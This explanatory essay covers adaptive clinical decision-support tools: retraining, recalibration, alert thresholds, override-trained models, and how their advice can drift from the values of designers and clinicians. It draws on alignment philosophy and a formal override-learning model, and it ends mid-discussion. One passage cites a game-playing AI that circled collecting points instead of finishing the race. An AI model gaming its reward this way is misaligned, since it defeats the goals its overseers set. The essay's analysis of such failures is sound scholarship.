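# How adaptive clinical decision-support systems drift from the values of their designers and clinicians

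## What adaptive clinical decision support is and how it changes after installation

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, risk scores or recommendations. Much of it runs on fixed rules that people write and occasionally revise. Some newer systems keep changing after a hospital installs them. Makers retrain them on recent records, hospitals tune them to what staff accept or reject, and language models give different answers depending on a user's instructions and history. These changes can keep a system accurate, but they can also alter which harms the advice guards against and which patients come first, sometimes without anyone deciding this. Assessing these systems therefore involves values as well as accuracy, because their advice may have moved away from what their designers intended or from what clinicians would endorse on reflection.

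### An alert, a risk score and an assistant

The simplest kind of decision support is the alert. When a physician orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, for example, a window interrupts the order. The physician can cancel it or override the alert. An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change what the system recommends. Studies of rule-based alerts report override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*. Many overrides are sound, since allergy records contain errors. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss correct alerts.

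A risk score is a numerical estimate of a patient's chance of some event. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Every 15 minutes, the model's second version gives each patient in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert. Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using this version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes other ways for a score to reach staff, such as dashboards, worklists of high-risk patients, and links to ready-made sets of orders.

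The newest kind is an assistant built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. A doctor might ask it whether an 84-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and a history of falls should take a blood thinner, and it would write a few paragraphs comparing the risks of stroke and bleeding. Those paragraphs leave more room for judgement than a score does, because the order of the options and the emphasis on the warnings can both influence the reader.

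### Adaptive and locked systems

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), the US professional body for the field, defined adaptive clinical decision support (CDS) in a 2021 position paper with Carolyn Petersen as lead author. AMIA's *Nation’s health and bioinformatics experts establish policy agenda for ‘Adaptive CDS’* summarizes it as decision support that can learn and change its performance over time, incorporating new clinical evidence, new types and sources of data, and new methods of interpreting them. AMIA's *Adaptive CDS Background* traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Sim, Gorman, Greene and colleagues on "evidence-adaptive" systems, whose knowledge base would keep up with published research and local practice.

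AMIA contrasts adaptive decision support with "static" decision support, which gives the same output for the same input. Regulators more often call such a system "locked". A locked system changes only when someone deliberately releases a new version.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that most authorised AI devices are locked, and that any later modification needs controlled validation and regulatory assessment. China's national regulator does not allow a device to keep learning while in clinical use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. In the European Union, an update may trigger a fresh conformity assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that this burden often leads manufacturers to sell a static model.

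Exact figures are harder to find. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) put at about 1,450 in June. A commercial guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), counts 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September. The FDA cautions that its list is not comprehensive, and neither total is a count of locked devices. The closest figure comes from *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). It found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan that lets the maker carry out stated changes without a new application, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Devices with such plans need not learn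 continuously. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a diagnostic tool for lung disease, used one to retrain a locked model, test it against the original accuracy targets, and release the result.

These numbers cover only regulated devices, and much decision support falls outside that class. US law exempts some software whose recommendations a professional can independently check. AMIA also said that health systems already routinely use tools they build themselves, and that these tools are likely to be free of any federal regulation. As for language models, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device by June 2026. So most of the adaptation clinicians encounter probably happens in the settings around locked models, in hospital-built tools and in general-purpose assistants,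 rather than in authorised, self-updating devices.

### Routes of change

Scheduled retraining is the most familiar way these systems change. The maker, or a hospital's own data team, refits the model on newer records and releases the new version. *Learning from drops* describes updates of increasing scope, from adjusting the baseline risk, to re-estimating the weight of each predictor, to adding new predictors. A fixed schedule may not be the best way to time updates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes work by Davis and colleagues on a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, they compared the original model, a version retrained every year, and a version updated only when monitoring showed a need. The monitored version, which was retrained once and given two smaller corrections, was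 better calibrated, while the original overpredicted risk. However, the systematic review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* found signs that implemented models often lack any strategy for updating.

The team that retrains a model can compare the old version with the new one, but clinicians depend on being told about the change. Eglovitch reports that among the US change plans that include a plan for notifying users, 70% rely on labelling or instructions for use and 33% on a notice in the interface. A busy clinician would be most likely to see the notice in the interface.

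Local recalibration adjusts a model to one hospital's patients. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the event. In its simplest form the correction takes the original risk *p* and computes a new risk *p′* from

logit(*p′*) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Changing *a* raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk, and changing *b* spreads the risks out or draws them together. As long as *b* is positive, patients stay in the same order of risk, but the group above a fixed alert threshold can change. With *b* = 1 and *a* = −0.4, a patient's predicted risk falls from 25% to about 18%, and an alert set at 20% no longer fires.

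A model can therefore rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event scores higher than one who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance. Ma, Jia and Zhang found in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* that a score could keep ranking people well from one survey wave to the next while its absolute risk estimates became inaccurate. When the error was mostly global and there were few recent outcomes, adjusting *a* alone was more reliable than refitting the whole model.

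The Epic model can change more than this formula can, because its parameters can be refitted to a site's own records. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had the model refitted before going live, so that first fitting is part of installation and only later ones would count as change after it. The threshold score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. Differences between the patients must account for some of that gap. Still, a nurse who moved from one hospital to the other would see the same 0-to-100 scale and could easily misread a score. The supplier and the hospital's technical staff make this kind of change and can inspect it, but bedside staff see only the score.

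Hospitals can change alert thresholds without changing the underlying model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for first evaluations of its sepsis model, but each health system picks its own. Many hospitals also mute repeat alerts for some hours so that staff are interrupted less often. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on past records from three hospitals, the AUC across individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They attribute the drop to early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis and which silence the alerts that would have come closer to its onset.

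A hospital can also use clinicians' overrides to decide which alerts to show. Staff may look at which alerts clinicians dismiss most and raise the threshold for showing them, or they may train a second model to predict clinicians' responses and hold back alerts it expects them to reject. The scoping review *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* lists such predictive models by Liu and colleagues and by Poly and colleagues. *Beyond Human Error* notes that most of the evidence for these filters comes from simulation, and calls for trials to check that they do not suppress genuine warnings. Overrides also give a model limited information to learn from. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify a patient's home medications that fired whenever a physician opened the task before the pharmacist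 had finished. Dismissals of this prompt reflected the hospital's workflow and gave no information about whether the medications needed checking. The hospital's informatics staff or the supplier make these adjustments and can read the settings, but clinicians cannot easily notice the changes because a suppressed alert never appears on the screen.

Per-user settings change the system for one clinician. Where the software permits it, a clinician can hide a category of low-priority warnings, move a score off the main display, or save a favourite set of orders so that it appears first. The clinician knows about the change, at least when making it, but a colleague who takes over the patient may get different prompts from the same record and have no reason to suspect it.

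Language-model assistants can also change in a way that has no real counterpart in older software. The developer or the hospital usually writes standing instructions that the software places ahead of every question, such as to keep answers short, follow the local antibiotic guideline, or recommend referral when in doubt. Editing one line can change the advice for every user at once, without retraining. Users often cannot read these instructions. Some assistants also store past conversations and feed parts of them back into the model. If a physician has repeatedly dismissed suggestions to refer, the assistant may suggest referral less often. This change builds up through use, without anyone deciding on it as a committee decides on a threshold, and it differs from one user to the next.

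Finally, the supplier may replace the underlying model. Many assistants send each question to a model run by another company, which can switch to a new version under the same product name. The firm that sold the assistant to the hospital may or may not get notice, and the hospital may learn of the change only because the answers read differently. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* notes that continuously updated models do not fit rules written for locked algorithms, and that performance can change between versions. It raises the same problems with systems that draw on outside sources of knowledge, whose output can change when the source does. Outsiders may struggle to find out which products contain AI. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports a study of 1,546 software entries in the European device database, in which 386 products had documented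 AI functions but only 28 of those could be recognised as AI from the database.

### Drift in performance and drift in values

Performance drift is a change over time in the accuracy of a system's predictions. Even when its accuracy is stable, a system can undergo value drift, in which the trade-offs in its advice shift over time away from those its designers set or its clinicians would endorse on reflection.

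Suppose a triage tool picks 100 emergency patients a week to see first, in a department where 100 a week need urgent care. In its first year it finds 80 of them each week. The 20 it misses are ten younger patients with chest pain and ten older patients with confusion. After retraining it still finds 80, but now it misses two of the younger patients and 18 of the older ones. Its accuracy has not changed, but older patients with confusion now wait longer, without anyone having decided that they should.

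Calling this a drift in values requires distinguishing values from preferences. A preference is what a clinician chooses, or says they would choose, in a given case, for whatever reason. A value is a standard for judging choices as good or bad, such as patient benefit, autonomy or fairness, and a person's own choices can fail to meet it. A physician at the end of a long shift who dismisses a prompt to ask about a patient's wishes on resuscitation has shown a preference. If she also believes that patients should have a say in such decisions, her choice fell short of one of her own values.

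Afdideh and colleagues show the same separation in a working model. To test a set of release rules, they retrained a sepsis model step by step on intensive-care records, some of which they had deliberately distorted. The AUC was 0.92 for two consecutive versions, but sensitivity, the share of septic patients flagged, rose from 0.70 to 0.82, and specificity, the share of other patients correctly not flagged, fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had sepsis, the later version would catch about 12 more of them and raise about 90 more false alarms. The release rules returned "approve" for both versions. Because the researchers engineered the sequence, it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. A shift of any size is not drift if the designers chose it and the clinicians endorse it. But if a hospital had settled on the earlier balance because its nurses could not answer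 more alarms, the later version would have undone that decision with almost no change in AUC.

In practice the two kinds of drift overlap. When a model starts to overpredict, more patients cross a fixed threshold, so a loss of calibration also changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Averages can also hide a change in which patients the errors affect. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which follows surgical prediction models from 2014 to 2023, notes that current practice is to monitor and update one common model for the whole patient population. It proposes tracking "fairness drift" as a separate part of maintaining a model.

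## Why fitting clinicians' preferences is not the same as sharing their values

How often clinicians accept a system's advice is an unreliable measure of its success, because the acceptance rate can rise when the system has come to repeat choices that the clinicians themselves would not defend. The rate also tends to rise when they find the system useful, and hospitals may be tempted to rely on it because it is easy to count and available before patient outcomes are known.

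Suppose a hospital installs a tool that recommends for or against blood thinners for patients with an irregular heartbeat. These drugs prevent strokes but make bleeding more likely, and doctors may hesitate to give them to patients who fall. The tool's designers meant it to weigh the two risks for each patient and to remind the doctor to ask which one the patient fears more. Among the first 100 patients with a history of falls, the tool recommends treatment for 70. The doctors treat 40 of those 70 and none of the other 30, so they agree with the tool in 70 cases. The maker then retrains the tool on the doctors' decisions. For the next 100 similar patients, it recommends treatment for about 40, and the doctors agree with it in 95 cases.

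Suppose that senior doctors review the 30 cases in which patients went untreated against the tool's advice. In 12 cases they agree with the decision, because the patient understood the risk and refused, or had only weeks to live. In the other 18 they conclude that the patient should have had the drug, and that the doctor on duty didn't give it because they were tired, feared blame for a bleed, or did not know how to adjust the dose for weak kidneys. The retraining did not distinguish between these two groups.

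### Intended, embodied and realised values

Philosophers of technology distinguish between intended, embodied and realised values. Intended values are the ones designers aim for, and realised values are the ones the system serves in practice. A system embodies a value if its designers built it to serve that value and, because of that design, it does so when people use it properly. A tool built for safety does not embody safety if it makes nobody safer even when used properly, and neither does a tool that protects patients only by accident.

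In the blood-thinner case, the designers wanted the two harms to be weighed fairly and the patient to have a say. If the first version's recommendations were sound, it reflected those values, but practice fell short of them because 18 patients missed a treatment they should have had. The hospital could have addressed this without changing the tool, by teaching its doctors about dosing or putting a pharmacist on call. After retraining, the tool is also at fault, and a doctor who follows it faithfully will undertreat patients who fall.

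The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, writes that a system can "disembody" a value it originally embodied by adapting itself until it no longer promotes that value under normal circumstances. Retraining by a maker who does not inspect the result can have much the same effect. Van de Poel expects AI systems to be more prone to this than older technologies, because their properties depend on how they evolve as well as how they were designed. Careful design helps, but it cannot deal with consequences that nobody could have foreseen or that depend on choices people have yet to make. His argument is conceptual. He shows how a system could lose a value but does not estimate how often this happens.

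Other philosophers deny that a machine can contain values. They define values as what people hold to be important, and they describe software as a set of instructions and numbers. On their view, people attribute values to software because of its effects where people use it. Suppose the hospital closes the clinic that monitors patients on blood thinners. The tool's code and advice stay the same, but following the advice now leads to more bleeds, and staff who used to call the tool protective start calling it reckless. It would be odd to say that the code had lost a value when the code had not changed.

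This objection is a fair criticism of careless talk about "embedding" values. Van de Poel could accept much of it, since he treats an AI system as technology together with the people and institutions around it. The idea of value drift still holds if it refers to two things we can observe. The first is the trade-off in the tool's advice, such as how many of 100 patients who have fallen it recommends treating. The second is what people think of that trade-off when asked. Neither requires the code to contain values. But the objection does give us reason to look for drift outside the code as well. Even a locked tool can come to serve different values when a clinic closes, and rewriting its code may not fix that.

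### What a system could align with

If values belong to people, one might expect a system to stay aligned by following what people want. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things this could mean, and the blood-thinner tool would behave differently under each.

A decision-support tool could follow clinicians' instructions. But if a doctor told it to keep the risk of bleeding as low as possible and it followed her instruction literally, it would never recommend a blood thinner. Gabriel illustrates this failure with a program trained to maximise its score in a racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

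The tool could instead follow her intentions. She presumably meant that it should avoid bleeds that are not worth risking, which would still let it recommend treatment for many patients. But if she wrongly believes that a single fall rules out treatment, a tool that follows her intentions will repeat her mistake.

The maker of the blood-thinner tool trained it on revealed preferences, which are what a person's behaviour suggests she wants. Gabriel points out that many different goals can explain the same behaviour. A doctor who decides not to treat may fear bleeding, fear being sued, not know the right dose, or be respecting a patient's refusal. Unless doctors record their reasons, no analysis of their decisions will separate the 12 defensible cases from the other 18. Behaviour also reveals preferences only about situations that people have faced, so it is a poor guide to rare emergencies.

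Gabriel's deeper objection is that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority. People choose things that harm them. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also adjust their wants to what they have come to expect, so someone with few opportunities may stop hoping for more. The first problem is worse in medicine, because a clinician's bad choice mainly harms the patient. A doctor paid per procedure may lean towards procedures, and one who trained before a drug existed may avoid it out of habit. Whole departments can also adjust their wants. If the monitoring clinic has been full for years, doctors may have stopped referring patients to it, and a tool trained on their orders would treat the shortage as a choice. How often such motives shape prescribing is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by specialty and country.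 The argument requires only that they sometimes do, and that the record of choices does not show when.

Collecting more of the same data would not solve this. Random slips tend to cancel out over thousands of decisions, but fear of blame and lack of skill may lead most doctors to err in the same direction. Training a system on more of their overrides would then reinforce the shared mistake.

A more demanding target is the doctor's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she were rational and had all the facts. This would correct for her ignorance about dosing. But Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, observes that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal. A perfectly informed doctor could still care more about avoiding a lawsuit than about preventing a stroke.

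The tool could instead promote interests, meaning what is objectively good for someone. In medicine that person is most obviously the patient, and a tool that served her interests would not copy the doctor's tiredness or fear. But interests do not determine what anyone may do. A patient may be better off with the drug and still have the right to refuse it, and two patients' interests can conflict when the clinic has only one free appointment.

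Gabriel's last target is values, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. He favours this approach because principles can combine the other targets, letting people direct the system within limits that protect everyone else. For the blood-thinner tool, such principles might let a doctor's considered judgement change the advice, make a patient's informed refusal final, and give no weight to the hour at which the doctor clicked "dismiss". Gabriel admits that in practice a system can follow only people's beliefs about value, which may be wrong. Those beliefs are still a better guide than behaviour, because people can state, debate and revise them.

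### Whose values count

In the invented case, senior doctors decided which refusals were defensible. Others might have sorted the 30 cases differently. The designers may have given a major bleed a fixed weight, say half that of a stroke. A doctor may feel worse about a bleed she caused than about a stroke she failed to prevent. A patient who nursed her husband after a stroke may accept almost any risk of bleeding to avoid having a stroke herself. The hospital has to staff the monitoring clinic. An insurer pays for the drug this year, but a different insurer may get the savings from a prevented stroke years later.

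People hold different and reasonable beliefs about value, so Gabriel thinks the task is to find fair principles that they can endorse on reflection despite their disagreements, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it in. This shifts attention to who has the right to decide, and on what basis.

The most plausible view is that patients, clinicians, institutions and designers should each decide different parts of clinical advice. The patient has the strongest claim to say how bad a stroke or a bleed would be for her. Clinicians are best placed to judge whether general advice fits a particular patient, and they are responsible for the treatment. Hospitals and payers may limit which treatments are available, since money spent on one patient can't be spent on another, but they should do so openly and give reasons. Designers have to choose a starting balance between possible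 harms for the tool to recommend anything. They are responsible for stating that choice, but it gives them no authority over how a patient weighs those harms for herself.

A record of accepted and rejected advice doesn't show who rejected the advice or why. Whether an insurer refused to pay, a patient refused to take the drug, or a tired doctor didn't consider the advice, the data show only an untreated patient. A system trained on that record will give each party influence in proportion to how often it got its way.

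The division works less well where one setting has to serve everybody. A ward cannot run its sepsis alert at a different threshold for each patient, depending on how many false alarms that patient would tolerate. Somebody has to pick a single threshold for people who disagree, so the fairness of the procedure matters more, including whether patients had any part in it.

### When leaving the designers' intention is a correction

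Designers make mistakes, and a system that could never depart from their intentions would preserve their mistakes. Suppose the designers of the blood-thinner tool didn't consider patients with only weeks to live. Doctors keep declining to start a preventive drug for these patients, and the tool stops recommending it for them. This change departs from the design but improves the tool's recommendations.

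Van de Poel argues more generally for leaving such room. Engineers often try to restrict how people can use a machine, as with a chainsaw that runs only if the user holds down a safety switch. He accepts this when the added safety justifies it, but he thinks systems should usually stay open to deliberate human intervention. His reasons are partly democratic, since users may have different priorities from the designers, and later users may have different values again.

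Technology can change people's values. In *Understanding technology-induced value change*, Van de Poel (2022) summarises an account that he and Olya Kudina developed from the work of the philosopher John Dewey. They treat values as tools for judging situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and revise when those values fail in a new situation. Some revisions apply only to the new situation. When people first met Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, they worked out more specific notions of privacy for that device, but their general idea of privacy didn't change. Other revisions spread more widely, as when embarrassing old posts led people, and around 2014 the courts, to recognise a "right to be forgotten" online. Sometimes a new value appears, such as sustainability or, in response to opaque machine learning, explainability. Van de Poel therefore suggests that designers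 might build AI systems that people can later adjust to new values. An advisory system that could not be adjusted, built when doctors hid cancer diagnoses to spare their patients, would have kept recommending that they do so after the profession had changed its mind.

However, an apparent local value may only be a local failing. If a hospital undertreats older people, anyone who infers its values from its clinicians' orders will conclude that undertreatment is one of those values. A change in a profession's practice over time may likewise reflect a new bad habit rather than a reasoned correction of an old one.

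The Deweyan account helps to separate fitting clinicians' preferences from sharing their values, because it describes a process in which someone meets a situation that feels wrong, works out the problem, reaches a judgement and tries it out. Van de Poel distinguishes the immediate, unreflective reaction from the value that results from judgement. Retraining on acceptances skips the steps between them and turns an immediate reaction, such as a dismissal at three in the morning, into advice for the next patient. The doctors' treatment of dying patients might well survive reflection, but the retraining did not depend on whether it would.

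### Change over time and differences between hospitals

If systems are allowed to follow local values, the same patient can get different advice in different places. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, argue that the ethical debate has paid too little attention to this. They distinguish "diachronic evolution" (changes in a system over time) from "synchronic variation" (differences at one time between copies of the system at different sites). Copies that learn from their own hospital's records will diverge, because hospitals differ in their patients, procedures and ways of collecting data. Eventually, two copies will probably produce different outputs for the same record.

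They see several ways in which this could harm patients. A system that goes on learning can pick up false associations after installation. Their example of such an error is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because of a true but misleading pattern in its training data. The system can also suddenly lose abilities as new learning overwrites old. Clinicians have to trust the advice enough to heed important alerts but not so much that they stop checking it, which is hard when the tool is subtly different at each encounter. Conversations with patients also suffer, because a doctor may have good reason to rely on a system that is more accurate than the alternatives and still be unable to explain what would have changed its recommendation.

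Hatherley and Sparrow raise the objection that clinicians already cope with new treatments and with hospitals that do things differently. They reply that adaptive systems may change faster than clinicians can adjust. The strength of that reply depends on how often the system changes. A new version released once a year with a notice is not much harder to absorb than a revised guideline, but a model that updates every night is. Since most authorised devices are locked, the worry applies more to hospital-built tools and language-model assistants.

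Making every copy identical would not remove the ethical problem. Variation threatens equity because the quality of care may depend on which hospital a patient attends. But Hatherley and Sparrow point out that preventing variation may worsen care for particular patients or groups whom a locally tuned system would have served better. One technical option is federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its own data. It requires computing equipment and standardised records that many hospitals may not be able to afford. And if doctors at most hospitals undertreat people who fall, the shared model will learn to undertreat them everywhere, including at any hospital that had been treating them properly.

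Hatherley and Sparrow also expect some clinicians to steer these systems by choosing what data they enter, much as people manage their Spotify recommendations. That would give clinicians a say in how a system develops, but their influence would be hidden and unequal, because the most determined user would shape the advice that colleagues get.

Hatherley and Sparrow think that adaptive decision support is unlikely to affect informed consent, because doctors do not normally have to tell patients which technologies informed their recommendations. They see more of a problem where an adaptive system helps to deliver the treatment, as in robotic surgery. In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified*, Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) also ask whether using such systems amounts to research. If it does, patients could expect the ethical review and consent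 that research normally requires.

### Which of a person's changing preferences should count

So far, a change has counted as good if clinicians would endorse it on reflection. But their reflective views can change too, and the system may be one cause. After two years with the retrained tool, the senior doctors might look at the 18 untreated patients and see nothing wrong.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which discusses AI in general, argues that preferences come in layers, from passing wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. These layers change over time, and people form them partly through the tools they use. Aligning a system with someone's preferences therefore means choosing which layer to use, and from what time. The paper cites work by Carroll and colleagues on how standard training methods make that choice implicitly. Methods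 that imitate demonstrations favour a person's early preferences, training on human feedback favours later evaluations, and recommendation engines favour whatever engages people now. The maker of the blood-thinner tool made such a choice by training it on bedside decisions rather than the later review.

Kanwal and Tran propose that a system may try to improve a person's well-being only within five constraints. It should not set the layers of preference against one another, and the person should, looking back, endorse what happened. The system should stay within a limit on how far and how fast it shifts what the person wants. It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those wants. When the person's real aims are uncertain, it should keep options open.

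The limit on influence is the one that bears most directly on doctors who have got used to a tool. Let *θₜ* stand for a person's preferences at time *t*. The method compares the preferences one would expect with the system, *π*, and under some baseline, *π₀*:

Δ(*t*) = *d*( E[*θₜ* | *π*], E[*θₜ* | *π₀*] ),

where *d* is a measure of distance. Each Δ(*t*) must stay below one ceiling, and their sum over the whole period below another. Suppose that after a year the doctors who use the tool would treat 45 of 100 sample patients, while similar doctors without it would treat 55. The distance is then 10 patients in 100, and the hospital has to say whether that is too much.

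Doctors' approval in hindsight is not a sufficient test, because a tool that had taught them to accept undertreatment would pass. The limit on influence could rule out that tool, but it would also count against one that quickly taught doctors something true. The condition on factual error helps distinguish doctors who changed their minds because they learned the real risk of bleeding from doctors who merely got used to a lower rate of treatment.

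Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch without experiments, and they leave the distance measure, the ceilings and the baseline open. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences are already harmful, such as discriminatory ones, and that deciding which changes are improvements takes a further value judgement. Their model is also harder to apply in medicine because it aims at the well-being of the person whose preferences change. The doctor's preferences change, but the patient may have the stroke, so the model has to account for the patient's claims separately.

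### Telling adaptation from drift

These arguments suggest a test that a hospital could use. Anyone reviewing a change in a system's advice can ask four questions:

1. Which trade-off changed, and for which patients? The answer should be in cases: "of 100 patients who have fallen, it now recommends treating 40 instead of 70".
2. What drove the change? New evidence, a different mix of patients, recorded refusals and an openly agreed limit on resources are acceptable causes. Fatigue, fear of blame, payment, habit and lack of skill are not.
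3. Do clinicians endorse it when they know what changed and why, and can judge sample cases away from the pressure of a shift? Some of them should be people who have not been using the tool.
4. Could the hospital justify it to the patients who lose by it, and did those with a rightful say over that trade-off have one?

A change is legitimate adaptation if it passes the test and drift if it fails, whether or not the designers intended it or clinicians accept it. The retrained blood-thinner tool fails on the second question because its new advice mixes good reasons with bad ones. The hospital should keep the exception for dying patients, respect refusals case by case, and restore the earlier advice for everyone else. It can do this only if doctors recorded their reasons at the time.

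The test will not always give a clear answer. Doctors may invent respectable reasons afterwards, and reviewers who know that a patient later had a stroke will judge the decision more harshly. Clinicians and patients may also still disagree once they have heard all the facts. In that case the change is contested, and the hospital has to decide what to do about it and openly take responsibility for the decision.

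People can apply such a test to a change only if they can see it, trace it to someone responsible, and undo it. Van de Poel proposes to secure these conditions with "meta-values", which apply to how a system is allowed to evolve, whereas ordinary values such as safety apply to what it does. He suggests transparency, accountability, reversibility and adaptability, and wants designers to build them in as constraints that later learning cannot remove. People could then find out how and why a system changed, and return it to an earlier state if they disliked the result.

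He deliberately leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and is more likely to change. He would have people decide those values for each system and keep them open to revision. For the blood-thinner tool, the hospital could keep debating how many patients to treat, but no update could erase the record of what had changed or make the change impossible to reverse.

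Because of this restraint, a tool could satisfy every meta-value on the list and still come to neglect older patients, as long as the neglect was visible, a named person was in charge, and an earlier version could be restored. Reversibility also applies only to the system, as van de Poel acknowledges, and restoring an old version does not help a patient who had a stroke in the meantime. A hospital that adopts the meta-values therefore also needs to write down the balance it wants between strokes and bleeds, so that its staff can tell when the advice has moved away from that balance.

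## Formal models of systems that learn from clinicians' overrides

The maker of the blood-thinner tool treated every refusal as a correct answer. A more careful maker could try to work out why clinicians refused and let only some refusals change the advice. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical design for doing this and describes several ways it could still go wrong.

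Singh and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject, because they all work for Altitude, a New York company that runs a system of this kind. Altitude says on its hiring page that it aims to raise clinicians' performance, starting with nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe). It had raised $5.4 million by October 2025, according to STAT News' *As more nurses deliver primary care, an AI startup wants to guide* (2025). The claim that many overrides reflect a lack of skill suits a business that sells help with skills. The claim may still be right, but nobody has yet tested it independently. Singh and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that validation was under way, but do not appear to have published any results by early October. The paper's override rates are illustrative, so it is evidence about how such a system would behave under certain assumptions,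 not about what has happened to patients.

### From an override to a training example

The main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The software advises the patient's primary care clinician to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The software stores the patient's condition, the recommendation, the response, what the clinician did instead, who the clinician was and how the clinic gets paid. Weeks or months later, it adds the patient's outcome.

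A clinician can accept, reject or modify a recommendation. A clinician who rejects a suggested drug and orders a referral instead gives the system a pair of actions, one preferred to the other for that patient. If the clinician only dismisses the suggestion, the software has to complete the pair by linking the dismissal to the clinician's next order for the same patient. Chatbot developers train their models on similar pairs, which they collect by asking people which of two answers is better. A modification is more informative than a rejection. If the clinician prescribes half the suggested dose, the system learns that the advice was nearly right but the dose was too high. An acceptance counts as preferring the recommendation to whatever the clinician would otherwise have done.

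The same response can mean different things, as in the paper's example of three clinicians. The first, an experienced internist (a specialist in adult medicine), checks the patient's kidney function and potassium before accepting the advice to start a drug. The second, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started it on his own, so he refers the patient. The third is equally new and accepts, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, even though only the internist assessed whether it suited this patient.

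### How the formula uses skill

Singh and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns choices between pairs of options into a score for each option. They add a term for the clinician's skill:

P(accept) = σ( *β*(*κ*) · [ *R*(recommendation) − *R*(alternative) ] ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*R* is the reward model's score for an action in a given patient. *κ* is the clinician's estimated capability in one area, such as heart-failure drugs, on a scale from 0 to 1. It determines *β* through *β*(*κ*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*, where both constants are positive. If the recommendation scores one point higher than the alternative, a skilled clinician with *β* = 2 would accept it 88% of the time, and a less skilled one with *β* = 0.5 would accept it 62% of the time. If the two actions score the same, every clinician would accept the recommendation half the time.

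In training, the system also multiplies each clinician's contribution by the same term, *β*, so a skilled clinician's override changes the scores more than a beginner's.

The score also depends on how the clinic gets paid. A clinic that charges for each visit earns money from a referral, while one that earns more when patients improve quickly loses money from the delay a referral causes. Singh and colleagues say the right action combines clinical and economic value. A higher score can therefore mean an action is better for the patient, the clinic's finances, or both, and someone reading the recommendation could not tell which.

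### Five kinds of override

To decide what the system should learn from a refusal, Singh and colleagues divide overrides into five types:

| Type | Example | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows that the patient has stopped taking their medicines, but the record does not show it | The information the system holds about patients |
| Judgement | An experienced internist has the same information and refuses the drug because the patient's potassium is high | The reward model |
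| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time today to explain the drug | Nothing; the system leaves this override out |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the drug | The system's description of the clinic and its rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the help on offer |

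If the maker of the blood-thinner tool had sorted refusals this way, a doctor's uncertainty about dosing would have led to training for the doctor rather than different advice from the tool. But none of the types covers a patient's own refusal. The closest is context, which would treat the refusal as a missing fact about the patient rather than a decision the patient had a right to make.

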